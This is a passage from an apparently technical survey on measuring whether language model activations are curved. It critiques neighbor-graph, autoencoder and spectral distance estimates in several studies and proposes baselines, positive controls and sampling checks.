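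Projection can also create short circuits by placing distant points on top of each other. For example, projecting a helix along its axis gives a circle, so points one full turn apart land in the same place. A projection that drops the direction of least variance would do this to a wide, short helix, because that direction would be its axis.

Damrich and colleagues encountered both problems when they projected noisy circles and other loops before searching for holes. Results got worse as they kept more components, because more noise remained, but were also poor when they kept fewer than the shape needed. Rescaling the components to equal variance did not consistently help. They concluded that the approach depends on knowing the data's true dimension, which is usually unknown.

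The number of components to keep depends on how many directions the manifold bends through, which can be much larger than its intrinsic dimension. For example, the years in GPT-2 have an intrinsic dimension of one, so an analyst who kept only one component would flatten their curve into a line.

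## What have studies of model activations measured?

Researchers were interested in measuring how flat activations are before large language models existed. In *Why Deep Learning Works*, Brahma, Wu and She (2016) considered the idea that deep networks succeed partly because their higher layers flatten manifold-shaped data, but noted that it was unclear how to measure the flattening. Geodesic distance was an obvious candidate but hard to compute. *Toward a Geometric Theory of Manifold Untangling* (2023), from the same line of research, describes this difficulty as a long-standing open problem and a reason to avoid distances altogether.

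Since 2025, several studies have estimated geodesic distances in language model activations. They show that distances along the data often track what the activations represent, but they don't yet show how curved the activations are. The largest average ratios of neighbor-graph distance to straight-line distance are around 2, which is close to what flat data would give when paths have only two or three edges. Other ratios compare lengths in different units, so they don't measure curvature.

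| Study | Data points | Neighbors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modell and colleagues | years in GPT-2, dates and colors in text embeddings | smallest k that connects the graph (10 for years) | graph distance correlates with distance between years (0.99, on a log scale) and dates (0.97) |
| Xu and colleagues | about 2,000 characters | at least 3 × the intrinsic dimension | graph distance identifies the more similar character in 66–68% of cases, against 61–62% for straight lines |
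| Zhao | sentence embeddings | 10, 15, 20 and 30 | average R between 1.82 and 2.41 |
| Choi and Weber | 20 or 16 emotions | k that best preserves neighborhoods | ratios of 1.00–1.80 and 0.80–1.42 (10th to 90th percentile) |
| Raval and colleagues | activations for four concepts | no graph | many ratios far above 1 |

### Do graph distances match what the activations represent?

Modell and colleagues asked whether the length of a path along a manifold reflects the distance between the concepts its endpoints represent, such as the time between two dates. Their theory assumes only that when two concepts are a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their unit-length vectors is about 1 − cd², for some positive constant c. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which here is about 2cd². Each short step along the manifold is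 therefore about √(2c) times as long as the matching step between concepts. Adding up these steps shows that the length of a whole path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path between concepts.

The tests used three sets of data: years, dates and colors. The data for the years 1900 to 1999 came from layer 7 activations of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few components each, isolated the part that represents the year. The data for dates and colors came from an OpenAI embedding model that turns a text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. The color names came from a public survey, excluding pale and very bright colors, names that could also mean a fruit or gemstone, and some other outliers.

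Ranking the points for years by graph distance from the average position of 1900, with k = 10, reproduced calendar order almost perfectly. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.97 and the Spearman was above 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings.

The graph distances did not match the number of years between points, because recent years were farther apart along the curve. Modell and colleagues therefore replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus that year, using 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. On this scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. The Pearson correlation between these rescaled distances and the graph distances was 0.99; it is 1 if two quantities are perfectly proportional. For dates, measured around the yearly cycle, the correlation was 0.97 without rescaling. The evidence for colors around a wheel of hues was weaker.

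The 0.99 correlation depends partly on a logarithmic scale that the researchers chose after the plain scale had failed. Pearson correlation is also a weak test here, because distances along the curve that followed the logarithmic scale exactly would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with plain differences in years.

The number of pairs can also make such a correlation look better supported than it is. A hundred years give 4,950 pairs, but many of their paths share the same stretches of the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* similarly correlates distances along a surface fitted to activations with distances along a surface of the model's output probabilities. It excludes pairs of points on the same path between two concepts, because their distances would raise the correlation by construction.

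None of these correlations measures curvature, because doubling every graph distance would double R and leave the correlations unchanged. The noisy straight line in the previous section had an R of about 2, yet its graph distances would rank distant points correctly and be nearly proportional to distance along the line.

The evidence for bending is stronger for the dates, because they form a loop. Mikhail Gromov proved that every closed curve has at least one pair of points with an R of 1.57 or more. For the years, the evidence is a plot of three principal components in which the curve visibly bends. Scaling the activations to length one probably contributed to that bend, since it bends even a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin.

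The good match for text embeddings also depends on preprocessing. Modell and colleagues projected the embeddings onto their first few principal components and found that a low-dimensional projection was usually necessary. They doubt that the discarded components were mostly noise, because these often had clear structure. The measured distances therefore describe only the part of the embedding chosen to fit a simple idea of dates or colors.

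They also warn that kNN graphs are "prone to short-circuits causing enormous errors" and that reasonable estimates often require pruning the graph by hand, which can build the expected order into the result.

Xu and colleagues compared distances with behavior rather than with a known scale. They gave three models descriptions of about 1,500 synthetic personas and 500 literary characters. To represent each character, they subtracted the activations the model produced without a character from those it produced with one, then averaged the differences over 40 questions.

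They then used the models' answers to 150 other questions to measure how similarly the characters behaved. Each test item had a reference character, one that behaved similarly, and one whose behavior differed from the reference's by at least three times as much. A distance measure got the item right if it put the similar character closer to the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

| Distance | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
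|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, with directions rescaled (Mahalanobis) | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Isomap | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Graph with direction-dependent edge weights | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Xu and colleagues treat the step from the second row to the third as a test of curvature. But those two methods also differ in whether they rescale directions, so a cleaner comparison is between Isomap and the plain straight line, where the gain is 3.5 to 3.7 points. This gain shows that graph distances contain extra information about behavior, though the reason need not be curvature. A neighbor graph can also help on flat data with clusters, because it lengthens the path between groups that have few points between them.

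Their more direct evidence comes from Ollivier-Ricci curvature, which compares the neighborhoods at the two ends of an edge. This curvature tended to be positive for professions such as teachers and doctors and negative for fictional characters, and the difference remained among points in regions of similar density. They interpret positive values as sphere-like and negative ones as saddle-like. But in tests by Saidi and colleagues, a version of this measure barely distinguished saddle-like, flat and sphere-like surfaces. The values for characters may therefore reflect tight clusters and the sparse links between them.

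### Ratios from paths with two or three edges

Zhao reports the largest average ratios from a neighbor graph. The data are short sentences in seven tiers, which run from "Collapse" (despair and fear) to "Unity" (spiritual calm). Zhao embedded them with four models, scaled every vector to length one and averaged R over sampled pairs. The table gives the mean, with the median in parentheses:

| Model | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
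|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 2.36 (2.35) | 2.12 (2.22) | 1.97 (2.11) | 1.82 (1.72) |
| MPNet | 2.41 (2.41) | 2.16 (2.29) | 2.02 (2.16) | 1.84 (1.75) |
| MiniLM | 2.39 (2.44) | 2.16 (2.33) | 2.02 (1.88) | 1.85 (1.76) |
| Qwen | 2.35 (2.36) | 2.12 (2.24) | 1.99 (2.11) | 1.82 (1.73) |

Zhao notes that the ratio R exceeds 1 for every model and every k. But R depends far more on k than on the model. At any k, the four models' means are within 0.06 of one another, while raising k from 10 to 30 lowers each mean by more than 0.5. On a densely sampled manifold without short circuits, R should change little with k.

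Judging by the medians, R mostly reflects the number of edges in a path. For BGE, the median falls by 0.13 and then 0.11 as k rises to 20, but by 0.39 between k = 20 and k = 30. The medians for MPNet and Qwen also drop suddenly at that step, and MiniLM's drops one step earlier. This would happen if the path between a typical pair had three edges before the drop and two after it. Paths with many edges would shorten more gradually.

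Another of Zhao's measurements supports this explanation. For pairs of sentences in the same tier, Zhao recorded the share of points on the shortest path that belonged to that tier. With BGE at k = 30, 65.5% of the paths between "Growth" sentences left the tier, and the average share of points inside it across all the paths was 77.8%. The paths that left therefore had an average of about 34% of their points outside. A path with two edges has three points, and both ends are in the tier, so if the path leaves the tier, exactly one third of its points are outside. For all seven tiers, the average share outside among paths that left was between 33% and 36%, so most of these paths probably had a single point between their ends.

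Flat data can give ratios close to Zhao's medians. Suppose 1,000 points come from a Gaussian cloud with 50 independent directions, which has no curvature. Two typical points are about 10 apart, and the ten nearest neighbors of a typical point are about 7.4 to 8.0 away. At k = 10, the shortest path between most pairs has about three edges, so R is roughly 2.2 to 2.4. At k = 30, edges reach to about 8.4 and most pairs need two, so R is roughly 1.5 to 1.7.

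Zhao did not compute the ratio on flat data. The study's controls, which use random directions and shuffled labels, apply to a separate test of whether one direction predicts a sentence's score. Zhao acknowledges that the data set is small and the sampling may be sparse, but does not give the number of sentences.

Zhao also found lower ratios within tiers than between distant tiers. Flat data could produce this pattern too, because similar sentences are more likely to share an edge, and R is exactly 1 for any pair that shares one.

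Choi and Weber worked with far fewer points, one for each emotion. They asked models to name the emotion in Reddit comments from a labeled data set and kept the activations from correct answers, averaged over all tokens. They included only emotions with at least 100 correct answers, which left 20 for Gemma-2-9B and 16 for Mistral-7B. They used classifier accuracy as the distance between two emotions and gave each classifier equal numbers of examples of both.

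For Gemma, the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance was 1.00 at the 10th percentile and 1.80 at the 90th. The average classifier accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer, and accuracy cannot exceed 1, so most of the 20 emotions were about equally far apart.

The spread of variance across dimensions also suggests that the emotions are nearly equidistant. Choi and Weber computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions share the variance. It was about 17 for Gemma, and it would be 19 for 20 points at exactly equal distances. When points are nearly equidistant, pairs with an edge have a ratio of 1 and pairs without one have ratios near 2, as in the flat Gaussian data in the previous section. For example, if two emotions are 0.95 apart and the path between them has two edges of 0.85, the ratio is 1.70/0.95, or 1.79. A graph of nearly equidistant emotions could therefore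 produce the whole range reported for Gemma.

### Why some ratios fall below one

For Mistral, the same range was 0.80 to 1.42. A ratio below 1 is impossible if both distances come from the same true metric. In any metric, going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). A path through a graph is a series of such detours, so it can't be shorter than the direct distance between its ends.

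In a footnote, Choi and Weber attribute occasional negative eigenvalues to their dissimilarity being "merely distance-like". Some dissimilarity measures violate the triangle inequality, including 1 minus cosine similarity, which they used to check their emotion maps. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the direct distance between the outer two is 1, but each of the two smaller steps is 0.29, so the path through the middle vector is 0.59 times as long as the direct distance.

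Using plain accuracy as the distance is unlikely to be the problem. A classifier that guesses between two emotions is right about half the time, so any two accuracies add up to about 1 or more, and no direct distance is greater than 1. They also tried a rescaled version, twice the accuracy minus 1, which can make the direct distance longer than the two steps combined. For example, accuracies of 0.95 for the direct pair and 0.70 for each step become distances of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.40. The two steps total 0.80, so their ratio to the direct distance is 0.89.

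A second footnote, attached to the ratios, suggests another explanation, because it describes how Choi and Weber chose the number of dimensions for an embedding. The ratios may therefore compare distances in two maps, one from Isomap and one from classical scaling, instead of distances in the graph. A map with few dimensions usually shortens distances, so the ratio can fall below 1 if the Isomap map shortens a distance more than the classical scaling map does. Under either explanation, none of the published ratios is R, even those above 1.

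Choi and Weber base little of their argument on these numbers. They call the emotion spaces "almost Euclidean", and their clearest evidence for a bend comes from one-dimensional maps. In one dimension, Isomap preserved neighborhoods better than linear maps did, by a median of 0.16 for Gemma and 0.13 for Mistral on a scale from 0 to 1. With more dimensions, the difference was generally below 0.03.

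They attribute the improvement to a V shape in the data, with positive emotions along one arm, negative ones along the other and neutral at the corner. Isomap can unfold a V into a line. But two straight arms that meet at a corner also raise R, so each arm could be a single straight direction.

### Distances learned by an autoencoder

Raval and colleagues measure distances with trained variational autoencoders instead of neighbor graphs. In each autoencoder, an encoder compresses an activation into a short list of numbers, called its latent coordinates, and a decoder turns those coordinates back into an activation. The decoder's outputs form a smooth surface in activation space, and the researchers measure distances along it.

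The tool for this is the pullback metric, which assigns a length in activation space to each small step in latent coordinates. *Differential geometry for generative modeling*, a textbook, defines it through the Jacobian J, the table of rates at which each activation coordinate changes with each latent coordinate. A small latent step v moves the activation by about Jv, so

squared length of the step = (Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

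The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which varies from point to point if the decoder is nonlinear. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps under this metric, and the geodesic is the shortest path between two latent points.

Raval and colleagues applied this to activations for self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), with 5,682 to 8,268 examples per concept. They sampled 500 pairs of activations for each concept and adjusted a path between each pair until it was as short as possible. They divided each path's length by the straight-line distance between the pair's latent coordinates. They rejected linearity because many of the ratios were far above 1 and the ratios differed between concepts.

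In this ratio, the path length is in activation units, while the straight-line distance is in latent units. If the decoder is linear and triples every length, its outputs form a flat plane and the geodesics are straight lines, but the ratio is 3 for every pair of points.

A linear decoder can also produce a spread of values. If it stretches lengths by a factor of 2 along one latent coordinate and 5 along another, with the two at right angles in activation space, the ratio varies between 2 and 5 depending on the pair's direction, even though the surface is a flat plane. Neither high ratios nor differences between concepts are therefore enough to show curvature.

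Training makes large ratios likely. Variational autoencoders have a penalty that pushes the latent coordinates toward a standard Gaussian, which has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. If the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along some direction, the decoder has to stretch the matching coordinate by roughly 10. Multiplying all activations by 10 and retraining would raise the ratios about tenfold without changing the shape of the data.

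Raval and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that ratios would cluster near 1 for a space that is "locally linear and isometric". Isometric means that the decoder preserves distances when it maps latent coordinates to activations. A ratio other than 1 may therefore mean only that the decoder changes distances, and the linear representation hypothesis does not specify whether an autoencoder preserves them. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would put both lengths in the same units.

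Other parts of the method can also affect the ratio. The metric includes a term for how quickly the decoder's uncertainty changes, which lengthens some paths. Raval and colleagues also average the metric over several autoencoders to lengthen paths where their outputs differ. Long paths may therefore reflect gaps in the data as well as bending. Their appendix describes autoencoders trained independently, each with its own encoder and decoder, so the same latent coordinates could represent different activations in different autoencoders. This would make the average hard to interpret.

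They tested the ratio on artificial data with known curvature, placing points on patches of spheres with a radius of 10/κ, where κ ran from 0.1 to 20, and mapping them into 512 dimensions with a random linear map. The ratio rose with κ, so it responds to something that changes with curvature. But all these surfaces were curved, so the test doesn't show that the ratio is 1 for flat data, let alone at different scales.

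Changing a sphere's radius doesn't change R if the angle between the points stays the same. Two points 60 degrees apart have a true R of 1.05 whether the radius is 100 or 0.5. The true R rises with κ only if the patches cover wider angles on the smaller spheres.

*Geometry of Deep Generative Models for Disentangled Representations* (2019) describes an earlier study that made a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. In 2018, Shao and colleagues found that geodesic and Euclidean distances differed little on the surfaces learned by variational autoencoders, and concluded that these surfaces, though nonlinear, had low curvature.

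Xu and colleagues use edge weights that create a similar mismatch within a neighbor graph. Where nearby characters have a variance of λ along some direction, a step in that direction has a weight of about its length divided by √λ. If λ is 0.04 in every direction, the weight of a path is about five times its length, even when the data is flat. Xu and colleagues nevertheless treat a ratio near 1 as the sign of a locally flat manifold.

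These weights also depend on how densely the characters are sampled. If a point's neighbors evenly fill a d-dimensional ball of radius ρ, the variance in each direction is ρ²/(d + 2). An edge that reaches the surface of the ball then has a weight of √(d + 2), or about 4.7 for d = 20, for any ρ. A path's length therefore depends more on how many edges it has than on the distance it covers, so paths across dense regions are longer. The constant that Xu and colleagues add to λ for stability reduces this effect, and so does a high intrinsic dimension. In 20 dimensions, making a region ten times denser lengthens a path across it by only about 12%.

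Xu and colleagues rank pairs by their ratio to identify where following the manifold should differ most from moving in a straight line. A constant factor in the ratio would not change this ranking.

### Shapes that the method supplies

In some methods, the researcher chooses the shape of the curve before measuring it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes one that fits a smooth curve through the average activation of each class, in an order the researcher specifies. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages. The paper notes that this method requires labels and a prior choice of shape, and that it gives no path between activations that lie off the curve.

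Such a curve gives an R above 1 for some pairs whenever the averages don't lie on a straight line. For example, suppose the averages for the seven days of the week were all equally far apart, with no sign of a weekly order. The curve from Monday to Thursday would still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, so it would be at least three times as long as the straight line between them. If the days were put in any other order, the same would be true for any two days three steps apart.

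*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* also includes a flat baseline, which is a competing way to choose paths rather than a set of artificial flat data. It uses the ordinary Euclidean metric on the model's 4,096-dimensional activations. The paper's objection to this metric is that two activations can be far apart and still produce the same output. That is a reason to weight directions by their effect on behavior, but it isn't evidence that the activations lie on a curved surface.

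Researchers have also used Isomap to argue for linear structure. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) applies it to models that process both images and text. Each point is the average representation of a concept, and in one version of the model the points form straight "rays" that persist as k increases. The researchers interpret these rays as concepts encoded along linear directions. In a version trained differently, the structure fades at higher k.

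Rays that persist at high k show mainly that a linear map contains them. As k grows, more pairs of points share an edge, and graph distances approach straight-line distances. Once every pair has an edge, Isomap gives the same map as principal component analysis, which is linear. Persistence at high k doesn't rule out bends, because the added edges can cut across them.

When a neighbor graph is disconnected, the analyst also has to choose how to measure distances between its pieces. *HOLE* (2025), which studies the shape of activations inside neural networks, uses graph distances within each connected piece and Euclidean distances between pieces. If the Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the points themselves, pairs in different pieces would have an R of exactly 1, while pairs within a piece could have any R of 1 or more. An average R over all pairs would then depend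 on how many pieces the graph has, and therefore on k.

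## Which controls separate curvature from estimation error?

An estimated R of 1.8 is hard to interpret on its own because flat data can also produce it. An analyst can narrow down the possible explanations by running the same procedure on artificial data of known shape, then varying the number of neighbors and the sample size. Each control rules out only some explanations.

### Flat baselines

The simplest baseline is a Gaussian cloud with the same spread as the activations:

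1. Compute the mean and covariance of the activations before any rescaling.
2. Draw the same number of points, n, from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Apply the same rescaling, projection, neighbor rule and k, and calculate the same summary of R.
4. Repeat this, say 99 times, to see how much R varies by chance.

If the activations were Gaussian, their R would exceed all 99 baseline values in only about one study in a hundred. When a study scales its activations to length one, the baseline points also end up on a sphere. The baseline R then includes the curvature that scaling creates, so any excess in the activations' R must come from something else.

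The covariance determines how many directions share the variance, and so how strongly distances concentrate. Small samples make the number of directions look too low. If the variance is spread evenly over 500 directions, the covariance of 100 sampled points has a participation ratio of only about 83. Distances in a baseline built from that covariance concentrate less than in the real data, so even Gaussian data could exceed their own baseline. Estimating the covariance from a larger pool of activations reduces this problem.

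An R above the baseline shows that the data are not Gaussian, but clusters alone could cause that. Suppose three tight clusters lie at the corners of a right triangle whose two shorter sides have length 1. With r = 1.1, the graph connects the clusters along those sides but not along the third, which is 1.41 long. The shortest path between the two most distant clusters is therefore about 2 long, which gives an R of about 1.41 without any curvature.

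A second baseline should therefore have clusters but no curvature within them. An analyst can sample one from the trained models released with *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which fits mixtures of factor analyzers to language model activations. Each mixture divides activation space into regions. To generate a point, the analyst picks a region at random according to its weight, starts at that region's mean, moves a random distance along each of a few fixed directions, and adds noise. Every region is flat, but the regions can differ in position and orientation.

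This baseline becomes too strict if the mixture has many regions, because short flat pieces can trace a curve. Four straight segments along the semicircle from the earlier examples would give an R of 1.53 between its ends, close to the true value of 1.57. Real curvature would then not exceed the baseline. One remedy is to keep the scatter within each region but draw new region means from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the old ones. This preserves the clustering and removes any curve that the clusters lie along.

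### Positive controls

Activations can be curved even if their R doesn't exceed that of a flat baseline, because the estimator may be too noisy to detect the curvature. For example, if the activations lie on a curve that bends through ten dimensions, a Gaussian baseline with the same covariance is a cloud that fills all ten. Paths through the cloud zigzag far more than paths along the curve, so the baseline can have a higher R.

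Positive controls measure what the estimator could have detected. The analyst places n points on a curve or sphere of known radius, adds noise that matches the activation noise in size and number of directions, and runs the usual procedure. The analyst then repeats this for several radii, including a completely straight version, to find the smallest bend that raises R above its flat value.

For the noisy line discussed earlier, where R is about 2.06 at k = 10, the matching control is 101 points along an arc of the same length with the same noise. If the arc is a semicircle, R between its ends is about 3.2, which is easy to tell from 2.06. If the arc turns through only 30 degrees, R is about 2.08, and chance variation could hide the difference.

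The control also shows why R should be reported for the most distant pairs of points, since an average over all pairs can miss a bend. On a clean semicircle, R is 1.57 between the two ends but averages only 1.08 over all pairs, because most pairs are closer together.

Small networks with known internal geometry make more realistic controls. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 16 coordinates per activation to add numbers modulo 53 and to reconstruct a separate list of eight numbers. The network represented the addition on two circles, which together occupied four dimensions, and used eight dimensions without circles for the list. Researchers could test a distance estimator on such a network before applying it to a language model, although this network is much smaller than a language model and keeps its two kinds of information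 almost perfectly separate.

### Sweeping the number of neighbors

If k is large enough to connect every pair of points directly, R, the ratio of path length to straight-line distance, is exactly 1 for any data, so the complete graph is a useful test of the code. If R differs from 1 for any pair, the path and the straight line are measured in different units, or the edge weights are not true distances.

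R must therefore fall to 1 eventually, and the useful evidence is how it falls. On a curved manifold with dense samples and little noise, R should stay nearly constant while edges are longer than the gaps between points but short compared with the bend. The table compares R between the two ends of a noiseless semicircle with R between the two ends of a noisy straight line. Each has 1,001 evenly spaced points, and the line has the same length and noise as before. Two points share an edge only if each selects the other as a neighbor.

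| k | R, clean semicircle | R, noisy straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.57 | about 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.56 | 1.34 |
| 300 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| 500 | 1.53 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 (complete graph) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The semicircle's R barely changes between k = 100 and k = 500, while the line's excess almost disappears. Zhao's ratios for sentence embeddings also fell steadily as k rose, without leveling off as the semicircle's R does.

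A plateau doesn't show whether the data has a bend or a hole, because paths around a hole also keep their length. Flat data in high dimensions can also produce a false plateau. In a Gaussian cloud of 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, most pairs have a path of exactly two edges for any k from about 50 to 200, so the median R stays just below 2.

Counting the edges in each path reveals this false plateau. At k = 100, the path between the ends of the semicircle has 20 edges and an R of 1.57, whereas in the Gaussian cloud R nearly equals the number of edges. If most paths in a study have only two or three edges, R is weak evidence about the shape of the data.

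The analyst can also check the longest edge in each path. If that edge makes up a large share of the path's length, the path probably crosses a gap in the sample or a short circuit. Removing the few longest edges and recalculating R shows how much the estimate depends on them, but not whether they are false.

The lack of a plateau isn't evidence of flatness, because the sample may be too sparse to produce one. With 2,000 points and an intrinsic dimension of 20, there may be no k at which edges are longer than the gaps between neighboring points but still short compared with the manifold's radius of curvature.

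### Changing the sample

Repeating the measurement on half and a quarter of the data shows how R depends on n. The analyst should do this twice, once with k fixed and once with k proportional to n, which keeps edge lengths about the same across sample sizes. If R falls as n grows with k proportional to n, zigzags in sparse data were probably inflating it. If R rises with n when k is fixed but stays steady when k is proportional to n, noise is a likely cause, because it lengthens short edges most.

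A stable R is informative only at low intrinsic dimension. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* gives an error bound of order ε^(2/3) at the best edge length. Ignoring logarithms, halving that bound takes about 3 times as many points on a curve, 8 times as many on a surface, and about a billion times as many in 20 dimensions. Doubling the sample in 20 dimensions lowers the bound by only about 2%, so R could look stable and still be far from its true value.

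Resampling shows how much R depends on which points were sampled. The usual bootstrap, which draws n points with replacement, is a poor choice because it draws some points several times, and the copies are each other's nearest neighbors at a distance of zero. They take up places among the k neighbors and reduce the effective sample size, a bias that Damrich and colleagues also note for persistent homology. Random subsets drawn without replacement avoid this bias. If many activations come from the same prompt template, the analyst should keep or drop whole templates, because activations that share a template are not independent.

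A result can also recur across resamples and still be false. Damrich and colleagues looked for loops that reappeared in three resamples of a noisy circle in 50 dimensions. With straight-line distances and noise above 0.1 per coordinate, the loop with the highest recurrence score was never the real one. At the highest noise level, a loop produced by noise reappeared in all three resamples.

### Distances that average over many paths

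A shortest path can depend on a single edge, so it's worth comparing shortest-path distances with spectral distances, which use many routes. One spectral distance is effective resistance, which treats every edge of the graph as an electrical resistor. It worked much better than shortest paths on the noisy circle described earlier. Another is diffusion distance, which compares where random walks from two points are likely to be after a set number of steps.

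Besides the circle, Damrich and colleagues tested both distances on two linked circles, a pinched circle, a sphere and a torus, with noise of up to 0.35 per coordinate. They scored each distance by the relative gap between the weakest real hole and the strongest spurious one, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no gap. Graph distances used 15 or 100 neighbors.

On the circle in 50 dimensions, the spectral distances scored near 1 up to a noise level of about 0.3, well above the level at which straight-line distances failed. They also did best on the other shapes except the torus, where effective resistance only matched straight-line distance and diffusion distance did poorly. When the torus was sampled more densely, both again outperformed straight-line distance. The sphere was a negative control because any loop on it can shrink to a point, and no method falsely detected a loop there.

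Damrich and colleagues isolated the effect of false edges by adding ten random edges to a 15-nearest-neighbor graph of a noisy circle in the plane. Shortest-path distances changed severely, but effective resistance barely changed.

These scores may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the best settings for each data set, which an analyst can't identify without knowing the true shape. But the spectral methods were not very sensitive to their settings. They also scored highest on six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, where biologists already knew how many loops to expect.

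Effective resistance has a serious problem of its own. It is proportional to the commute time, the average length of a random walk's round trip between two points. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2011), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, proved that in large graphs this distance usually stops reflecting the overall shape. If points u and v have d_u and d_v edges, the resistance between them approaches

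1/d_u + 1/d_v.

We can see why by treating the graph as an electrical network. Current can leave u through d_u parallel edges, which have a combined resistance of 1/d_u, and the same is true of v. So many routes connect the two neighborhoods that the rest of the graph adds almost no resistance. If distance is measured by resistance, the point with the most edges is therefore, in the limit, the nearest neighbor of every other point.

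The theorem requires that the number of edges per point grow faster than the logarithm of the number of points, and that the region have no severe bottleneck. Its bounds for nearest-neighbor graphs cover regions of two or more dimensions. According to von Luxburg and colleagues, about 1,000 points are often enough for the problem to appear, and fewer may be enough in high dimensions.

On a clean curve, the two endpoint terms contribute little to the resistance, because current has to travel along the curve from one point to the other. For 1,000 points around a circle with k = 10, the resistance between opposite points is about 4.7, of which the endpoint terms contribute only 0.2. Noise in many directions makes the graph less like a curve, so the endpoint terms matter more. Damrich and colleagues therefore subtracted these terms, using a correction proposed by von Luxburg and colleagues, and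 found this crucial at high noise levels.

Corrected resistance isn't always a true distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality and can be zero between two different points. In one five-point graph, the corrected distance between two points is 7/6, but the distances through a third point add up to 5/6. Spectral distances are still useful for checking whether the data contain a loop.

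### Local tests

An analyst can also look for curvature within small neighborhoods, without adding up long paths. One approach is to fit a tangent plane around each point with principal component analysis, then measure how much the plane turns from one point to the next.

The size of the neighborhood is critical. Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, show that the fitted plane points in a random direction if the neighborhood is smaller than the noise, and tilts if the neighborhood is large enough to include the bend. Random directions would look like strong curvature even on flat data. For a flat patch of radius r that contains N points with noise σ per coordinate, their bound on the error in the plane's direction is approximately

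(2√2/√N) × σ√(d(D − d)) × (σ + r/√(d + 2)) / (r²/(d + 2) − σ²(√d + √(D − d))).

The denominator must be positive, so r must be at least 0.14 for the noisy line. Limiting the error to about 0.1 radians takes roughly 5,000 points within 0.5 of the center, or 250 within 2, but the whole line has only 101. A wider neighborhood needs fewer points, but it is no longer local if the manifold bends within it.

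When noise and curvature are both too large, no neighborhood size works. Kaslovsky and Meyer express this as an upper limit on the noise variance σ² times a measure of squared curvature. For a curve, the limit is about one-eighth as high in 4,096 dimensions as in 50.

Mackey and colleagues compared two ways of finding tangent planes in their small network. Fitting planes to neighboring activations gave noisy results, because some neighbors came from other parts of the manifold. They got near-perfect results by starting with tangent directions at the network's input and calculating how the network transforms them. This method needs no dense sample of activations, but it describes how small hypothetical changes to the input would move an activation, which may differ from how activations vary across real prompts.

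A quadratic fit measures curvature more directly, by estimating how the data bend away from the tangent plane. Each fit has d(d + 1)/2 + 1 free parameters. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) warns that the fit is fragile when a neighborhood has only slightly more points than parameters.

Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation*, prove how fast the error can shrink at best. For a manifold with three bounded derivatives, the worst-case error is of order n^(−2/d) for tangent planes and n^(−1/d) for curvature. Halving the error in curvature therefore takes 2^d times as many points:

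| Intrinsic dimension d | Parameters in each quadratic fit | Increase in n that halves the curvature error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 | 4 times |
| 5 | 16 | 32 times |
| 10 | 56 | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 211 | about 1 million times |

With 2,000 points in 20 dimensions, each quadratic fit would need more than a tenth of the sample. The ambient dimension doesn't affect these rates, but they assume that the noise is very small and shrinks as the sample grows. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) develops noise-resistant curvature estimators but tests them only on manifolds of up to three dimensions. It argues that 50 points can reveal a circle despite considerable noise, but not a sphere unless the noise is low.

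Local tests don't avoid short circuits either. Aamari and Levrard prove that no method can reliably estimate tangent planes or curvature if the reach can be arbitrarily small. When two sheets nearly touch, a neighborhood contains points from both, and it is impossible to tell from the data which sheet a point belongs to.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a plane to the neighbors of each activation in language models and measures the share of the neighbors' variance that lies outside the plane. The share was around 0.00001 in every layer, which seems hard to reconcile with average ratios near 2.

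The two results are compatible, because a small patch of a strongly curved shape is still nearly flat. On a circle of radius ρ, an arc that extends a distance s to each side of its center has a share of about s²/(15ρ²) of its variance outside the tangent line. A share of 0.00001 would mean that s is about 1.2% of ρ, and pairs of points on the full circle could still have an R of 1.57. The share also depends on how many dimensions the analyst chooses for the plane. Ten neighbors and their central point span at most ten dimensions, so a ten-dimensional plane would fit them perfectly however much the manifold bends.

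## What would curvature count against in the linear representation hypothesis?

Proven curvature would count against the claim that a model stores each concept along one straight direction. Most other versions of the linear representation hypothesis, including the one many of its defenders now hold, are compatible with curvature. Curvature also matters in practice because it affects whether the straight line between two activations stays close to activations the model actually produces.

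### Four claims that share a name

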